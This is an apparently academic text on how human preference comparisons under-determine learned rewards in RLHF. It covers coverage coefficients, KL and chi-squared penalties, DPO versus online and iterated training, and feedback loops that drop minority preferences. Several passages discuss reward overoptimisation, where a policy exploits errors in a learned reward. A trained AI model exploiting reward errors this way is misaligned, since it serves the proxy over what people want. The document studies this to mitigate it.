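The record of which annotator made each comparison is the hardest field to repair later. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset has 169,352 comparisons from 115 people, but it doesn't show who made which comparison and has only one annotator per prompt. PRISM does show this, with a median of 19 comparisons per person, but it also has one annotator per prompt. An auditor can therefore look for consistent differences between PRISM participants across prompts, but can't check whether two of them would have chosen differently between the same responses.

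## Optimising a policy beyond the compared responses

An undetermined part of the reward does harm only if the policy can change its responses in ways that alter that part. For example, an arbitrary weight on religious content has no effect if the policy cannot write religious responses. The constant that comparisons leave open for each prompt is always harmless, because it adds the same amount to the reward of every response to that prompt.

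### Which ambiguities a use can tolerate

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) offers a general test. When the data can't distinguish between a set of reward functions, the ambiguity is harmless if they all lead to the same result in the intended use.

For an agent that acts over many steps, unlimited noisy comparisons of complete runs cannot determine the reward for steps the agent can never reach. They also cannot detect potential shaping, which adds a bonus when the agent enters a state and subtracts it when the agent leaves. Neither affects which policy is best, so the comparisons are enough to find it. Comparisons without random error may not be enough, because they show only the order of the runs. To choose between a safe outcome and a gamble, an agent also needs to know how far apart the outcomes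 are in reward.

These results assume that people compare every possible run and that the agent stays in the environment it learned about. Skalse and colleagues note that if deployment makes new states reachable, the learned reward in those states depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias. Optimising a language model can cause a similar problem even if the environment stays the same, because responses that were too rare for annotators to see can become common.

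Suppose the reference policy includes religious content in 4% of its condolence messages, and the reward model overrates those messages by 0.3 and rates everything else equally. The best policy under the KL penalty multiplies the odds of a religious message by e^(0.3/β). With β = 0.1, that factor is 20, and the share of religious messages rises to 46%. If the reference policy gave religious messages a probability of exactly zero, their share would stay at zero.

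### A small error and a large shift

The effect is easier to analyse if religious content, z, is continuous. Suppose z has a standard normal distribution under the reference policy and is independent of everything else that affects the reward. Suppose also that the compared responses were all equally religious, so the labels don't determine the reward model's weight on z, and that pretraining happens to set this weight to 0.3. If annotators are on average indifferent to religious content, the whole weight is spurious.

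The optimised policy's distribution of z is then proportional to

e^(−z²/2) · e^(0.3z/β),

which is a normal distribution with the same standard deviation and a new mean:

shift = error ÷ penalty = 0.3 ÷ 0.1 = 3.

(If the standard deviation under the reference policy is σ instead of 1, the shift is σ² times as large.) The KL divergence is half the square of the shift, or 4.5 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). The policy gains 0.9 units of learned reward and incurs a KL penalty of 0.45. Half its responses are more religious than 99.9% of the reference policy's responses, and annotators are no happier on average.

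These numbers would not alarm a developer. A reward gap of 0.3 means a choice rate of 57%, and a KL divergence of 4.5 nats from the reference policy is modest compared with the 23 to 35 nats reached in the PILAF experiment. About 180 labels on pairs one standard deviation apart would be enough to detect the error, but the dataset has no such pairs. A weaker penalty makes the problem worse, since halving β doubles the shift and quadruples the KL divergence.

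### Coverage coefficients

Coverage describes how well the compared responses represent those the trained policy will produce. Theorists measure it with coefficients that compare the policy π with the source of the data, usually the reference policy π_ref. The table gives three such coefficients for a shift of 3, this time assuming that the compared pairs came from the reference policy.

| Coefficient | What it measures | Value |
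|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio | The highest value of π/π_ref for any response | Infinite |
| Average density ratio | The average of π/π_ref over the policy's responses | About 8,100 |
| Feature coverage | The shift in average features, relative to the typical feature difference in the data | 2.1 |

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) uses the average density ratio, C, to bound the reward model's error. For a normal distribution, C is e raised to the square of the shift, which is e⁹ here. If the root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses is e₀, the average error on the new policy's responses is at most √C · e₀, or about 90 times e₀.

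That worst case requires the errors to be concentrated exactly where the policy goes. A linear reward cannot be wrong in such a targeted way, so the feature coefficient lets errors in reward gaps grow only 2.1 times. The difference between 90 and 2.1 is the value of the linearity assumption, and a neural network lies somewhere between the two. If the compared responses never vary in religious content, even the feature coefficient is infinite. (The trace criterion for choosing pairs is also a feature measure of this kind.)

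### Where the fitted reward fails and pessimism succeeds

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves with a four-response example that the usual method of fitting a reward and maximising it can fail when coverage is poor. If we take the responses to be condolence messages, the true reward gives religious content a weight of −1 and warmth a weight of 0.1.

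| Response | True reward |
|---|---|
| Warm and secular | 0.1 |
| Cold and secular | 0 |
| Warm and religious | −0.9 |
| Cold and religious | −1 |

Of n labels, n − 1 compare the two religious messages, and the remaining one compares the cold religious message with the cold secular one. The religious message has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, the fitted reward favours religious content, and a policy that maximises this reward writes a religious message, which is at least 1 unit worse than the best message. The expected loss stays above 0.1 however large n becomes, because every extra label compares the two religious messages.

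A pessimistic policy avoids this problem. It scores each response by its estimated advantage over a familiar response, minus a margin that is larger where the data are thinner. In effect, it maximises the low end of the interval an auditor would calculate for the reward difference. Here the interval is wide for the weight on religious content and narrow for the weight on warmth, so the policy writes a secular message, and its loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, when the data cover the best policy, no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

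A pessimistic policy can miss better responses that annotators never compared. If annotators compare only A, B and C from the running example, the policy writes C, which is the best choice for people who dislike religious content. People who like such content get a reward of 2 when they could have had 5 from E, and nothing about the policy shows that a better response is missing.

### Fixed datasets and the policy's own samples

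These margins are difficult to calculate for a large neural network, so developers rely on the KL penalty instead. How well this works depends on where they apply it. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares offline methods such as DPO, which train only on a fixed dataset, with online RLHF, in which the policy generates new responses during training and a reward model scores them. Humans don't label the new responses, so both methods use the same human data.

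DPO's loss depends only on differences between the two responses in a pair. Suppose the reference policy generates two responses half the time each, and annotators split evenly between them. A policy that generates each of them 45% of the time, and a third response the other 10%, has the same loss as the reference policy, even if the third response is gibberish. Song and colleagues prove a stronger version, in which DPO also gets the usual per-prompt constant right but can still put probability on a response that the reference policy never generates, making the KL divergence from the reference policy infinite.

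To rule this out, DPO needs global coverage, meaning that no policy under consideration may make any response more than C times as likely as the reference policy does. Online RLHF samples from the policy during training, so the KL penalty would apply when the policy produced the third response. If learned rewards lie between −R and R, the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy cannot exceed 2R/β, so online RLHF needs only local coverage, meaning that the data cover the policies within that limit.

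Local coverage is a weaker requirement but may still be demanding, because a response that the policy writes 1% of the time can be e¹⁰⁰ times as likely under that policy as under the reference policy and add only about 1 nat to the KL divergence.

Song and colleagues tested a hybrid called HyPO, which trains on the labels with DPO and uses unlabelled samples from the current policy to control the KL divergence. The table shows the results for summarising Reddit posts, as judged by GPT-4.

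| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO did better than DPO while staying closer to the reference policy, so some of DPO's movement away from that policy was wasted or harmful. HyPO's extra samples limit the damage from an undetermined reward, but they can't determine the reward because they contain no information about what people want.

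Moving away from the compared responses is also sometimes correct. In another example from the same paper, training a linear policy on comparisons of only two mediocre responses correctly raises the probability of a third, better one, because the three share features. The rank condition explains this generalisation, which fails in the same way if the reward is not linear.

### Penalties stronger than KL

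Huang and colleagues argue that a KL penalty is too weak when the data has poor coverage. If rewards range from 0 to R, the best policy under a KL penalty can make a response about e^(R/β) times as likely as it was under the reference policy. Their method, χPO, adds a chi-squared penalty equal to half of C − 1, which reduces the maximum ratio to roughly 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the maximum is about 11 instead of 22,000.

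The next table shows how often the optimised policy writes religious messages if the reward model overrates them. The reference policy again writes them 4% of the time.

| Overrated by | KL, β = 0.1 | KL, β = 0.27 | KL and chi-squared, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 46% | 11% | 11% |
| 1 | 99.9% | 63% | 33% |

For the small error, a developer could get the same protection by raising β. The chi-squared penalty differs for larger errors, because the density ratio grows roughly in proportion to the reward rather than exponentially. The penalty restrains the policy just as much when the high reward is accurate.

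If β is well chosen, χPO's loss relative to any given policy shrinks like √(C/n), where C is the coverage of that policy alone. *SquareχPO* (2025) restates the contrast with DPO, whose guarantee depends on the coverage of every policy it might have chosen. Poor coverage of a bad policy can therefore weaken DPO's guarantee even when the data cover the best policy.

Both penalties measure distance from the reference policy, and the theory assumes that the compared pairs came from that policy too. If annotators saw a filtered pool, or responses from other models, the reference policy may often produce responses that nobody compared. Neither penalty distinguishes these from responses like those the annotators saw. In the example with the free weight on z, a chi-squared penalty would reduce the shift, but the policy would still move in a direction for which the comparisons provide no evidence.

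### Fresh labels on what the policy now writes

In practice, optimising a learned reward tends to improve the true reward at first, but the true reward often falls later while the learned one keeps rising. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes this pattern, called overoptimisation, and the usual way to study it, using a large "gold" reward model in place of people.

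Many developers respond by collecting new labels on the current policy's responses, retraining the reward model and optimising again. This practice supports a reasonable argument that they need not worry about identification at all. The policy changes in steps, so they only need to know the reward near its current responses. Errors elsewhere would be harmless until the policy reached them, and new labels would then expose them.

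The objection holds in the example with the free weight. After the first round, the average religious content has moved by 3 standard deviations, but it still varies from response to response, so a thousand labels on pairs from the new policy would be enough to estimate the weight with a standard error of about 0.045. Optimising again from the reference policy with the corrected reward would typically shift the average by about 0.45 standard deviations instead of 3.

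*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) compares learning from a fixed dataset with on-policy DPO in theory. With a fixed dataset, the error shrinks only like √(C/n). On-policy DPO needs a first batch of roughly C preferences to find a somewhat better policy, whose samples then give the next batch better coverage. The paper argues that this happens without deliberate exploration.

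Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the practice over four rounds. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions. The researchers trained a 70-million-parameter reward model on these labels and used it to optimise a 410-million-parameter policy. They ran most settings with eight random seeds.

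In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original fine-tuned model kept positive gold scores even at high KL divergence. The gap between learned and gold scores narrowed over the first three rounds but changed little after that. In every round, though, the two scores diverged again once the policy moved far from the responses in the latest data.

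The best results came from training the reward model on the labels from all rounds and restarting the policy from the original model each round. When each round instead continued from the last round's policy, the policy's entropy fell, meaning its responses became less varied, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

Keeping old labels may have helped mainly by providing more data. When Wolf and colleagues mixed labels from all rounds but kept the total number fixed, the results were only slightly better than with the newest labels alone. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025), which also updates the reward model as the policy changes, found that training the reward model only on data tracking those changes made it slightly worse. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) likewise found that varied candidates are important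 early on, before training concentrates on the policy's own responses.

### Why overestimates and underestimates fare differently

On-policy labels correct some errors much better than others. Suppose the population is indifferent to religious content on average, as in the running example, and the reference policy writes religious messages 4% of the time. Among 1,000 random pairs from this policy, about 77 compare a religious message with a secular one. If these pairs differ in nothing else, the standard error on the value of religious content is 0.23. The estimate then has about a 9% chance of being at least 0.3 too low, and the same chance of being at least 0.3 too high. The table shows what happens next with β = 0.1.

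| After the first round | Estimate 0.3 too high | Estimate 0.3 too low |
|---|---|---|
| Share of religious messages | 46% | 0.2% |
| Secular–religious pairs in the next 1,000 | 496 | 4 |
| Standard error from the new labels alone | 0.09 | 1.0 |

If the estimated reward for religious messages is too high, the policy writes many of them, and annotators' comparisons correct the error. If the estimate is too low, the policy nearly stops writing them, so annotators see few comparisons that could correct it. If the developer then continues training from the new policy, using it as the next reference and keeping the same estimate, the share of religious messages falls to 0.01%, and only about one pair in 5,000 compares a religious message with a non-religious one.

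The objection is therefore correct that the policy's own data cover what it is about to do. This coverage protects against writing bad responses but does little to prevent the policy from failing to write good ones. In this example, half the population would have welcomed the messages that disappeared.

The same thing can happen when the average estimate is right. If most people mildly dislike religious messages, a policy trained on the average will stop producing them, and later rounds will collect almost no labels on them, even from the people who want them. A developer who afterwards wants to personalise the model, or to check whether opinion has changed, will not be able to do so from the recent data.

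### Evidence for a narrowing loop

There is good evidence that optimisation narrows a policy's output. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that, without a penalty, putting all the probability on the single highest-scoring response is an optimal solution, and that lowering the penalty weight β moves a policy towards it. *DIVE* (2025) reports that the loss of variety accumulates over repeated rounds of training. *REI* (2026) found that reinforcement learning for generating research ideas amplified the starting model's leanings until a few families of methods dominated. Its reward came from automatic checks of results, so this narrowing did not involve human preferences.

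*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) derives the long-run behaviour of policies trained repeatedly on comparisons of their own responses. If preferences consistently favour one response and each round uses the previous policy as its reference, the policy eventually produces only that response, even if every response had some probability at the start. Mixing in a fixed reference policy prevents total collapse, but the policy can still become highly concentrated.

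The evidence against the loop is mostly about average performance. Wolf and colleagues' policies improved over four rounds if they restarted from the original model, which also prevents a small share from shrinking further each time. Random selection is hard to beat in online DPO, which also counts against the loop. But these experiments used a single gold model with one set of preferences, so they could not show whether a minority's preferences had dropped out of the data.

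A developer could test this directly by planting a preference, as in an audit, and tracking it over several rounds of training. The developer would give a minority of simulated annotators a preference for something the first policy writes occasionally, then check after each round whether the current labels still reveal it. Comparing runs that continue from the last policy with runs that restart would show how much of any decline in detectability comes from the training loop.

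Developers can weaken the loop without waiting for that test, because they can send annotators responses that don't come from the deployed policy. *DIVE* draws more samples per question and reuses data from every earlier round. Reusing old labels preserves existing evidence but adds none about a contrast that was always rare. To get that evidence, developers can keep the deployed policy pessimistic while seeking out poorly covered contrasts when they collect data, as Zhu and colleagues suggest for active learning. If 100 of every 1,000 new labels went to secular–religious pairs from a separate source, the standard error on that contrast would be about 0.2 after one round and 0.1 after four, regardless of which responses the policy had stopped writing.
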